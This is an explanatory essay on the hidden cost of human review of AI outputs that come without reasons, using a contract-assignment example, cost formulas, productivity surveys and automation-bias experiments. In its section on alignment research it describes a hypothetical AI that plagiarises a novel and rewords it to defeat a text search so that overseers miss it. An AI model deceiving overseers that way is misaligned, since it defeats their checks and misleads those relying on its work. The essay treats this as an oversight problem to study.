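# What it costs to check AI outputs that come without reasons

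## What happens when a reviewer gets an answer and no reasons

In human review, a person examines an AI system's output and approves, changes or rejects it before anyone acts on it. In *Don't Trust. Verify* (2026), the former compliance officer Manuel Rochia calls it the default safeguard of AI governance. He says that companies write policies around it, that it satisfies auditors, and that it keeps a named person in the chain of accountability. How much protection it gives depends on how much work the reviewer must do to find out whether an output is right, and that depends heavily on what comes with the output.

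Suppose a company is selling a division and needs to know whether it may transfer, or "assign", an 80-page supply contract to the buyer. Many contracts forbid assignment or require the other party's consent. An AI system reports that this contract restricts assignment but cites no clause. A lawyer must approve the answer before the deal team uses it, and can read the 80 pages, accept the answer, or ignore it. Reading the contract takes the time the company bought the AI to save. Accepting the answer unchecked does not protect the company if it is wrong. If the lawyer ignores the answer, they must settle the question another way or let the deal go ahead without knowing.

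### Terms, and a limit

The AI's report on the contract is a *bare output*, which is an answer, score, label or draft that comes without reasons. If the AI had pointed to clause 14.2, or added a paragraph on how that clause works, the output would have included a *rationale*, meaning reasons given as selected passages or free text. *Verification* means establishing whether an output is correct, in this case whether the contract restricts assignment. *Re-derivation* is verification by doing the task again from the original material, as the lawyer does by reading all 80 pages and reaching an independent answer.

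Reviewers can check many unexplained answers without deriving them again. If an AI reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a reviewer can confirm it with one multiplication, while a person looking for those factors by trying the primes in order would need 23 divisions to find the first. When an answer is not quick to check on its own, a reason that makes it so is called a *certificate*. Some office tasks are also easier to check than to do. Ahuja (2026) argues in *The Checking Problem* that a tool pays for itself, even if people review everything it produces, where checking costs much less than producing, as in pulling fixed fields out of a document, but not where checking costs nearly as much as deciding.

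The contract falls between the two. A text search for "assign" may find the restriction within a minute and confirm the AI's answer. But if the AI had reported no restriction, the search would prove little, because the contract might use the word "transfer" instead, or treat a change of ownership as an assignment in a clause about something else. Outputs without reasons are therefore most troublesome when their correctness depends on a large amount of material and the reviewer has no shortcut through it.

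*Automation bias* is the tendency to use a machine's advice in place of one's own search for evidence. The lawyer shows it by taking the AI's report as a reason not to open the contract, which does no harm when the report is right. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong output, as when the contract contains no restriction and the lawyer approves the answer anyway. Researchers measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Neither term implies laziness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers reviewing AI-written code, describes a reviewer who skims a proposed change as making a cost-benefit decision, and this description fits the lawyer too.

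The last two terms describe the whole arrangement. In a *real review*, the reviewer has a substantial, measured chance of catching and changing a wrong output. In a *nominal review*, a person signs off, but wrong outputs pass almost as often as they would with nobody there. If the company's lawyers approve assignment answers without reading them, its review is nominal, even though every file shows a name and a date. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain how a procedure can look stricter than it is. Mandatory approval prevents a decision from going out until somebody clicks, but a person who clicks without exercising judgment is not an overseer. Legal tests of human involvement therefore have to cover more than whether a human was present.

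### Plausible is not the same as correct

Most reviewers check an output by asking whether it seems right, which falls between reading everything and reading nothing. Rochia describes analysts under time pressure judging whether an answer reads coherently and fits with what they already know. This check is legitimate and catches obvious errors and contradictions of known facts.

Checking whether an answer sounds plausible catches very little when the answer comes without reasons. "The contract restricts assignment" is plausible for almost any commercial contract, and an experienced lawyer might have guessed it without opening the file. Finding it plausible therefore tells the lawyer almost nothing about this particular contract. A longer output gives the reviewer more to react to, but that helps less than it once did. Length, polish and coherence used to be rough signs of an author's effort,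 as the economists Fahn and Li point out, but AI now produces all three easily, whether or not the claims are true.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, makes a similar argument about scientific papers. Ma writes that generating text produces plausibility, whereas the person verifying it has to check reliability. A referee must identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions that the author never wrote down, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. Much of this work is reconstructing an argument that the author had in mind but did not record, and every new reader has to repeat it. Ma's is a position paper and does not estimate how much work this takes. The same mechanism applies to the contract, where the problem is worse because the lawyer has only one sentence to work back from, while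 a referee has the prose of a paper.

Rochia's definition of verification is more demanding than the one above. It requires examining the process behind an output, including the inputs, the assumptions, the alternatives considered and the limits that the vendor built into the model. Few reviewers could verify anything by that standard, since most AI systems do not expose this information. The lawyer does not need it to learn whether the contract restricts assignment. It matters more in Rochia's case, where a firm relies on an AI summary of a regulation, somebody challenges the resulting decision weeks later, and the firm must justify its reading. Even there, a reviewer who had re-derived the answer and kept notes could justify it, though doing so would have taken as much work as writing the summary by hand.

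### Why the cost stays out of sight

Plans for AI projects usually estimate the hours saved, but the hours spent checking are harder to find in those estimates. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, traces this to two ways of counting time saved. On the "stopwatch view", time saved is what the clock shows when the task ends. On the "ledger view", it is the difference in time between the whole workflow with the tool and the whole workflow without it, each followed until somebody uses the result. One has to read that difference alongside the errors that slip through.

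Lijo separates the two with a thought experiment. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings, that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves twenty-eight minutes but leaves both wrong figures in the brief, and whoever finds them will have to make up that time.

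*GDPval* (2025) is OpenAI's test of AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI announced that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but added that the figures covered only the model's running time and billing and left out human oversight (quoted by Constellation Research in *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*). According to Lijo's account of the underlying paper, the speedup for GPT-5 falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models fail less often, so experts have less work to redo, but reviewing every output still takes them as long. Lijo calculates that review time alone would have capped the speedup at 3.6 times even if the model had made no mistakes.

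Ahuja notes that the best-known experiments on AI and productivity in coding, writing and consulting measured what people produced with the tool, but not the effort of checking it. Ahuja ran six document tasks typical of financial firms through four AI models and computed what share of the output a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1%. When the tool gave only answers, the share was 100%, because a reviewer with no signal of confidence has no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its source passages and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The share fell because the outputs could be sorted so that people inspected the doubtful ones. Ahuja did not time reviewers, so the study does not show how much a citation shortens each inspection.

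Checking is also easy to cut under a deadline, because its value is hard to see. A lawyer who spends a day checking the contract and finds that the AI was right has nothing new to show for it. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh observes that people who create something can see it progress and usually know when they have finished, whereas people who verify are looking for a mistake that may not be there, without knowing where it would be or what kind of mistake to look for.

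When reviewers do cut back on checking, the work moves to someone else. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, clients and colleagues among the people who end up correcting AI work that its first user did not check. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, in Accounting Today, reports a September 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab. In it, 40% of 1,150 US employees said that in the previous month they had received AI work that looked finished but turned out to be wrong or empty. The survey relied on people's memories and judgments, so it measures the scale of the annoyance better than the scale of the error.

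An organisation may not notice any of this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how, when supervisors have more work than they can handle, approvals continue at the usual rate and the institution appears from outside to work. Some reviewers pass or reject submissions in batches, while others go by the submitter's reputation or affiliation. The harm falls on the people whom the undetected errors affect. If the AI had wrongly reported that the supply contract was freely transferable, the company might learn of the mistake only when the supplier objected to the sale, long after someone had reported the hours saved.

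### Where the concern comes from

This problem arose in control rooms before it arose in offices. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, where a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look "acceptable", which is again a plausibility check. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Making operators keep a log to hold their attention did not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

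Bainbridge concluded that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to reach them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even where another method would be technically better. Otherwise an operator who disagrees can't trace the disagreement to its source. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The lawyer with the contract is better placed than a plant operator in one respect, because there is time to check the contract, although checking it is expensive.

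In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods discussed advice-giving programs, the expert systems of the time. In the typical program he imagined, the user enters data and the machine returns a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and nominally has authority over the machine, but in practice can only accept or override a finished solution. Woods feared that people in this position would either habitually reject the machine's output, finding grounds to call it unreliable, or stop deciding altogether, especially where a mistaken override would have serious consequences for them. He called this the responsibility/authority double-bind. Referring a problem to a human specialist rarely creates it, because the specialist generally takes over both the decision and the responsibility.

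Woods considered having users produce their own solution and compare it with the machine's. He objected that this merely has two parties do the same job, when the point of combining them is to do better than either could alone. He also quoted an account of a circuit designer whose program does nearly all of a layout but leaves five wires unconnected. The designer does not know why the program placed things as it did, and so has to rethink the whole problem. Woods's imagined program could offer an explanation on request, but he did not think this solved the problem. He wanted machines that criticise the user's own plan or warn of side effects. He wrote that very little was known about how well people could tell good machine solutions from bad ones.

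Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their operators intend, reached the same difficulty from a different starting point. One of them, Paul Christiano, called it the *informed oversight* problem, in which an overseer may be unable to judge an action without knowing what the system that took it knew. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses Christiano's example of plagiarism to show that this can happen even when the overseer is more intelligent than the system. An AI system asked to write an original novel copies an existing one, rewording it enough to defeat a text search. The theft would be obvious to a reader with both books side by side, but even a very clever reader who has only the new one may never notice it, because copying a book is easier than discovering which book was copied.

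Christiano proposed that the system produce a report along with each action, in this case a list of the works that the story draws on. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knew how to make training reward an informative report even when it exposes plagiarism and so lowers the story's score, or how to specify what kind of report would be enough for misbehaviour that the designers had not thought of. A cited clause helps the lawyer in the same way that the list of works helps the reader of the story, but the lawyer can always read the whole contract, whereas the reader would have to search a library.

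## Estimating the cost of a check with and without reasons

Four quantities are enough to estimate roughly what a cited clause saves the lawyer. *a* is the time the task takes by hand, *v* is the time it takes to check the reasons that come with an answer, *e* is the AI's error rate, and *d* is the *catch rate*, the share of wrong answers that the check exposes. Together they give a figure for the *verification cost*, the time and effort a competent reviewer needs to determine whether an output is correct.

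A reviewer who re-derives every bare output spends a on each case, whether or not the AI was right. With reasons, the reviewer spends v on each case, and a further a whenever the check exposes an error, because someone then has to do that case by hand. The average cost per case is therefore

v + e·d·a

If the check catches every error (d = 1), reasons save time whenever v is below (1 − e)·a.

Suppose the company selling its division has 100 supply contracts. A lawyer needs 40 minutes to read a contract and settle the assignment question, or 4 minutes to check a cited clause, and the AI is wrong about 10% of the contracts. Re-derivation takes 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. Checking the reasons takes 400 minutes, plus 40 for each of the ten contracts the lawyer has to redo, for a total of 800 minutes. Accepting everything takes no time and lets ten errors through. The threshold for v is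 36 minutes, so each check could take nine times as long without the total exceeding the time needed for re-derivation.

That holds only if the check exposes every error. If d is 0.8, the lawyer catches eight errors and misses two, and the total falls to 720 minutes. The worse check is quicker because the lawyer has fewer contracts to redo. A lawyer who opens every cited clause and notices nothing finishes in 400 minutes and passes all ten errors. As with Lijo's two analysts, the hours are of little use without the number of errors missed.

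The catch rate can also depend on which answer the AI gives. If the AI wrongly reports a restriction and cites clause 14.2, the lawyer catches the error by opening the clause and finding that it concerns payment. But the AI has no clause to cite when it wrongly reports that there is no restriction. If half of the ten errors are of this second kind and the lawyer catches none of them, the review takes 600 minutes and misses five errors. In all five, the AI has told the company that it may transfer a contract when it may not.

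### Two assumptions, and where the numbers come from

These sums assume that the lawyer never rejects a correct answer and never misreads a contract when re-deriving. Dropping the first assumption adds a term. If the lawyer wrongly rejects a share *f* of the correct answers, the cost per case becomes

v + e·d·a + (1 − e)·f·a

If the false alarm rate f is 5% and the lawyer catches every error, the lawyer redoes four or five good answers along with the ten bad ones, and the total rises from 800 minutes to 980. False alarms matter more as the AI improves. At an error rate of 2%, the lawyer redoes about five correct answers and only two wrong ones. The second assumption overstates the accuracy of re-derivation, since a lawyer on the seventieth contract will misread some of them too, but an independent second answer also has benefits that a time estimate leaves out.

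A company can find a and v by timing a couple of dozen cases of each. The error rate is harder to find, because the company has to re-derive a random sample of the AI's answers, and a good AI makes few errors. Checking a sample of 50 contracts takes 33 hours of reading, and if the true error rate is 2%, there is about a one in three chance that the sample contains no errors at all. To measure d, the company needs errors that it already knows about but the reviewer doesn't.

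### What the reviewer stands to gain

So far the calculation has counted the company's time. But the lawyer decides whether to check, and a missed error harms the lawyer and the company by different amounts. Suppose the rework and an awkward conversation with a partner are as bad for the lawyer as losing 120 minutes. At an error rate of 10%, a perfect check then saves the lawyer the equivalent of an expected 12 minutes per contract. Checking the reasons takes 8 minutes in all, 4 for the check and an average of 4 for redoing work, so it is worth the lawyer's time. Re-derivation is not, because it takes 40 minutes.

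If the AI improves and its error rate falls to 2%, the expected benefit of a perfect check drops to 2.4 minutes. Checking the reasons takes 4.8 minutes, so it is no longer worthwhile either. With these numbers, the lawyer breaks even on checking reasons at an error rate of 5%, and re-derivation is not worthwhile until the AI is wrong about a third of the contracts.

A more accurate AI therefore weakens the incentive to check, and this can cancel the improvement. At a 10% error rate, it is still worth checking for the lawyer whose check catches 80% of errors, and two errors in 100 contracts get through. If the error rate falls to 2%, the lawyer stops checking, and the same number get through. The company saves the time spent on checking but ends up with as many mistakes as before. That may be a fair trade, but the company is unlikely to know that it has made it.

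The company also stands to lose far more than the lawyer does. If it transfers a contract it had no right to transfer, it may have to renegotiate with the supplier or delay the sale. The estimate uses 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours of work, for this loss. The table gives the expected time per contract in minutes, which is the review time plus the expected loss from missed errors, assuming that a check of reasons catches every error.

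| | Lawyer, 10% errors | Lawyer, 2% errors | Company, 10% errors | Company, 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | 12 | 2.4 | 600 | 120 |
| Check the reasons | 8 | 4.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Re-derive | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At a 2% error rate, the lawyer does best by accepting everything, but the company would gain even from having every contract read in full.

The company's choice between the two kinds of check depends on the catch rate, d, and on how common and how harmful errors are. With d at 0.8 and an error rate of 10%, the company loses an expected 127 minutes per contract if it checks reasons, nearly all of it to errors that the check misses, so it should choose re-derivation, which takes 40 minutes. At an error rate of 2%, the expected loss from checking reasons falls to about 29 minutes, which makes it the better choice.

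To align the lawyer's interest with its own at a 2% error rate, the company would have to either double the lawyer's personal loss from a missed error, to 240 minutes, or cut the time for checking reasons from 4 minutes to 1.6. When the output comes without reasons, only the first option is available, and the loss would have to exceed 2,000 minutes before re-deriving the output was worth the lawyer's time. The company can also schedule time for checking, which would remove most of the burden on the lawyer, since checking is a burden mainly because other work is waiting. In the article republished by the Kansas Press Association, Karen Feigh similarly recommends giving workers who remain accountable for AI-assisted output the time, training and authority to verify it.

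Experiments with mazes have found that people weigh costs and benefits of this kind, though lawyers are unlikely to do the arithmetic explicitly. Two of Feigh's other points suggest that the calculations above are too optimistic. First, people are less likely to fix a mistake they have found if fixing it takes more work, so some errors that count towards d will still go out uncorrected. Second, d probably falls as e falls. Feigh compares verification to airport security screening, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones.

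### How long checking takes in practice

Feigh calls the time and mental energy that people spend on checking the "verification burden", citing a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. Her article gives no checking times from that paper, and she warns that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax". She also describes work that the formula omits, since finding an error starts a cycle of correcting and rechecking.

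The best time-use data come from software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

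The researchers also labelled what the developers were doing in screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. Because tasks took longer with AI, the review time was about 11% of the time the task would have taken by hand, close to the ratio of v to a in the contract example.

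The resemblance is partly luck. The 9% includes repairs as well as checks, and it leaves out testing and debugging, which the researchers labelled separately and which also check whether code is correct. The developers knew their projects very well, and 75% of them said they read every line the AI wrote. Most importantly, developers can read and run code, so we can infer little from the figure about outputs that can't be examined this way, such as a bare yes or no about a contract.

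The formula also assumes that the AI's answer is already available, whereas developers in the trial had to write prompts and wait for replies. They accepted fewer than 44% of the main tool's suggestions. After spending time reviewing or testing a suggestion and rejecting it, they sometimes tried another prompt and sometimes gave up. One developer lost at least an hour this way before solving the problem without AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the slowdown to developers spending more time specifying and verifying the work than they saved on doing it. That fits the recordings, but Becker and colleagues found evidence for five contributing factors, including the developers' familiarity with their code and their excessive optimism about AI, and they call this part of their analysis speculative.

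The AI in that trial dates from early 2025, and the slowdown has probably not lasted. METR (2026) began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states more firmly that recent models speed developers up materially.

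The new study gives completion times but doesn't separate out review time, and even the completion times are unreliable. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Anyone trying to time reviewers in an office will have the same problem. Asking people for estimates does not solve this problem. When METR (2026) surveyed people in May about the effect of AI on their work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's own staff estimated a smaller change in the value of their work than any other group did, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

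Most other figures rest on such estimates, and many come from companies with something to sell. The largest figure comes from Sage, which makes accounting software and advertises its AI as explainable. Its press release, *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), reports that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week "reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs". In February 2026, the research firm IDC surveyed 2,275 senior finance decision-makers and influencers for Sage, at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to Accounting Today, 48% of respondents estimated that they spend 15 or more hours a week on this checking, and 19% more than 30, which would leave little time for the rest of their work.

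Even if the 13 hours are right, they do not give a value for v, because Sage does not report how many outputs people checked in that time. Thirteen hours is enough for 195 four-minute checks or for fewer than 20 re-derivations of 40 minutes each. Only a workplace doing the re-derivations would have a serious problem with unexplained outputs.

The Sage survey is more informative about what people want. In it, 71% of respondents said they would reject a tool that was 99% accurate but could not explain its answers. The model shows why this can make sense. A finance director who has to vouch for every figure, and can check a figure given without reasons only by recalculating it, saves nothing by using the tool, however accurate it is. However, the question was hypothetical and came from a company that sells the alternative.

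Other vendors' polls give different figures for how much of the saved time is lost. Workday, quoted by Accounting Today, puts it at 37%, counting the time spent correcting and rewriting poor output. The workplace AI company Glean and university researchers surveyed 6,000 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. SmarterArticles' *Botsitting* (2026) reports that these workers said they saved 11 hours a week and spent 6.4 hours, or 58% of that, supervising the AI, which includes supplying it with context as well as checking. In a poll by the document software company Foxit, ordinary users said they saved 3 hours and 36 minutes a week and spent 3 hours and 50 minutes reviewing, a slight net loss.

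Much of the spread comes from differences in what each company counted, so averaging the figures would be rash, and applying the average to a particular office would be even more so. On a narrower question, 84.3% of respondents to a developer survey, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), said that generative AI had not reduced the time they spent on code reviews. In law, the claim that checking cancels out the gains is called the "verification-value paradox". Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the claim's proponent offers no data on how slow the checking is.

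### Is checking the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on the difference between a and v. In their model the cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

w × t / S

where *w* is the wage of an expert, *t* is the time until the truth about an outcome comes out, and *S* is the expert's experience. This is broader than v. It counts the whole period during which somebody is liable for an undetected error, which is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often tell how a decision will turn out, but experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes dearer even as it gets quicker.

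More computing power doesn't speed up human checking, so the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it grows. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate and affordable to verify the "Safe Industrial Zone", and work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Reasons can move a task from the risk zone to the safe one. In the assignment question, if the company will pay for 10 minutes of checking per contract, a bare answer that takes 40 minutes to verify is in the risk zone, while an answer with a reliable clause reference is in the safe zone.

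They conclude that human capacity to verify, rather than intelligence, will limit economic growth. The contract example shows how. In a 40-hour week, a lawyer can re-derive 60 answers. If the AI cites clauses and has a 10% error rate, the same lawyer can get through 300. If the AI never made a mistake and the lawyer still checked every answer, the limit would be 600, however many contracts the AI could process. Even if one agent's work is easy to judge, the reviewer's time limits how much can be checked when a hundred agents run at once.

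Firms then have a reason to skip the check. Catalini and colleagues argue that deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational", because the firm keeps the gains while others share the losses. The lawyer was in the same position toward the firm. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the junior tasks they used to learn from. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, cites research from the paper which found that employment had fallen by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That figure measures employment, and any loss of skill would show up only years later, as a higher v and a lower d.

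One objection is that verification is scarce partly by definition. When a machine can carry out a check, such as running an automatic test on a piece of code, Catalini and colleagues reclassify the check from verification to execution. The checks that remain therefore depend on human time. Whether verification will hold back growth, as they predict, depends on how many of these checks are left and how fast that number shrinks, and we can't learn either from the definition.

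*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about AI in scientific research, gives a reason to expect the gap between producing and evaluating work to shrink somewhat. It argues that evaluation time depends on the novelty of the work, the available evidence, the reader's expertise and the stakes, so the gap is not a fixed difference between machine and human speed. More capable models can also help with evaluation. The paper does not treat this as a full solution, because the same models may produce more interconnected material and draw researchers into fields they know less well.

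Catalini and colleagues distrust using AI to check AI, because two systems with the same blind spots will agree on the same mistakes, and their agreement will give people false confidence. This worry is serious when the second system's verdict replaces a person's, but less so when the AI finds the evidence and a person reads it. A lawyer who opens clause 14.2 can see that it forbids assignment without trusting any model. If two models both report that the contract contains no restriction, the lawyer has only their opinions and no clause to read.

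## How reviewers behave when checking takes effort

The arithmetic predicts that the lawyer stops checking when a check takes more effort than it is worth to them, and starts again when checks get easier or mistakes have worse consequences for them. In the 1990s, psychologists studying people who worked with automated aids instead attributed unchecked advice to a bias in how people use machines. The difference matters to anyone setting up a review, because a company can make checks easier more readily than it can remove a bias.

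In 1996 the psychologists Mosier and Skitka divided the mistakes that come from automation bias into two kinds. A person makes an *omission error* by missing a problem that the machine failed to point out, and a *commission error* by acting on the machine's wrong advice. Suppose the lawyer uses the AI to flag supply contracts that restrict assignment. If the AI misses a restrictive contract and the lawyer lets it through, the lawyer has made an omission error. If the AI flags a contract that the company may transfer freely, and the lawyer asks the supplier for unnecessary consent, the lawyer has made a commission error. The lawyer can guard against commission errors by reading only the flagged contracts, but guarding against omission errors requires reading all the others.

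### Overload, or a check that is hard to do

For a long time, the usual explanation was that people neglect to check because they are busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. If that were the only cause, a lawyer with nothing to do but check one contract would probably check it properly.

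Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared this view with studies published between 1983 and 2015. They found 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care. They included only studies in which participants could have checked the machine and done the task by hand. They then rated each task for *verification complexity*, or how complex it is to confirm that the automation is working correctly. They found automation bias among people doing a single task, typically when the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring and verification complexity was high.

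This idea also explains the older findings. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) suggests that verification complexity adds up across tasks done at the same time. Someone who supervises three automated systems has three things to verify, so multitasking may produce the bias by making verification harder. Verification complexity is similar to verification cost, but it depends more on mental load than on time. Reading 80 pages to find one clause takes longer than comparing eight medicines with a patient's allergies and test results, but it is less complex.

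The review establishes a loose association between complexity and bias. Diagnosis differs from monitoring in many ways besides the difficulty of checking. Few of the 40 studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the machine than without it, so the machine may not have caused some of the mistakes.

### A drug reference within reach

Lyell and colleagues included that comparison in their own experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct alerts for three patients, no alerts for another three, and wrong alerts for the remaining three, where it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The students could open a standard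 drug reference from the prescribing screen. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

With wrong alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine far more often than they did with no help at all, and in nearly two-thirds of cases they withheld a medicine the patient needed. Earlier experiments had found similar omission errors among people reading mammograms with computer prompts. Re-deriving the answer is also unreliable. As the first column shows, students who had a reliable reference but no alerts still missed about half the dangerous prescriptions.

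Students given wrong alerts did not make more errors in longer cases, although that would be expected if harder checks produce more bias. The short cases had three medicines and six pieces of information in all, and the long ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces. Students missed the dangerous medicine in 75% of the long cases and 79% of the short ones, and they followed the false warning in 64% of the long cases and 69% of the short ones. Both rates were lower in the long cases, but neither difference was statistically significant. Interrupting the students had no detectable effect either.

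Lyell and colleagues suspect that the long cases were not difficult enough to show an effect, since students without alerts also missed similar shares of the dangerous medicines in both kinds of case (48% and 46%). That explanation is reasonable, but the review's central claim still lacks support from the experiment best suited to provide it.

The software had also logged each time a student opened the drug reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used these logs to study how much students checked, excluding the interrupted cases. Students opened the reference at least once in 65% of cases. In those cases, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were correct. Alerts therefore reduced checking, as the arithmetic predicts for people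 who expect the software to be right.

Students who checked less tended to make more mistakes. Those who missed the dangerous medicine had spent 25% of their time in the reference, compared with 28% for those who caught it. Among students shown wrong alerts, those who followed the false warning had spent 24% of their time there, compared with 30% for those who didn't. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that reading less caused the errors. But the gaps are small, and conscientious students may both read more and already know more.

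Case length affected the checking but not the errors. The share of time spent in the reference fell from 34% in short cases to 20% in long ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a short case and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a long one, so students spent very roughly a minute in the reference either way. That is nearly 20 seconds per medicine in a short case and about 8 in a long one. Students seem to have done a fixed amount of checking regardless of how much material they had, so reviewers may check each item less as their workload grows.

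Many students also looked up the answer and still got it wrong. With wrong alerts, 46% made an omission error despite opening the page that showed the danger, compared with 35% without alerts. Of those who opened the page contradicting a false warning, 46% still followed the warning. Researchers call this *looking but not seeing*. A log showing that a reviewer opened clause 14.2 is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

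One explanation is that these students read without much effort, rather than being overwhelmed. In another analysis of the same experiment, published in 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students who made omission errors experienced a lower mental load than those who did not. They found no such difference for commission errors. The omission result seems at odds with the 2017 review, which connected the bias with high load and suggested reducing that load.

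### Making the check cheaper

The prescribing experiment varied how much the students had to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) also varied how much help people got with checking. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people accept as many wrong answers from an AI with explanations as without them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments had taken about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a passage to answer a question saves little effort by reading an AI's argument about the passage. Fok and Weld have since built a theory of useful explanations on the same idea.

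The experiment used mazes because their difficulty could be adjusted. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of which was correct, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The mazes measured 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggestion, a bare output. Others also saw the AI's route to the exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

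The AI was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests had scored 83.5%, so participants had no general reason to defer to it. They practised with feedback and then worked without feedback. Those given easy or medium mazes did 30, six of them with a wrong suggestion, and those given hard mazes did 15. Across the five studies, the researchers recruited 731 people online and paid them $4 each for about 20 minutes.

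The table shows the main differences in overreliance that Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated. A positive number means that people accepted more wrong suggestions in the first condition than in the second.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium against easy mazes, suggestion only | – | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Suggestion only against highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
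| Suggestion only against highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Suggestion only against highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written route against highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written route against highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

Judging by their size, these coefficients from a statistical model are differences in log-odds rather than percentage points. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route as with it.

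The first four rows come from the first study, which had 340 participants. When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones, as one would expect if people check less when checking takes more work. Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no detectable difference in easy or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted no difference in easy mazes, where a person can see the way out about as fast as they can trace the AI's route. They had expected the route to help in medium mazes, and they suggest it didn't because those mazes were still not hard enough.

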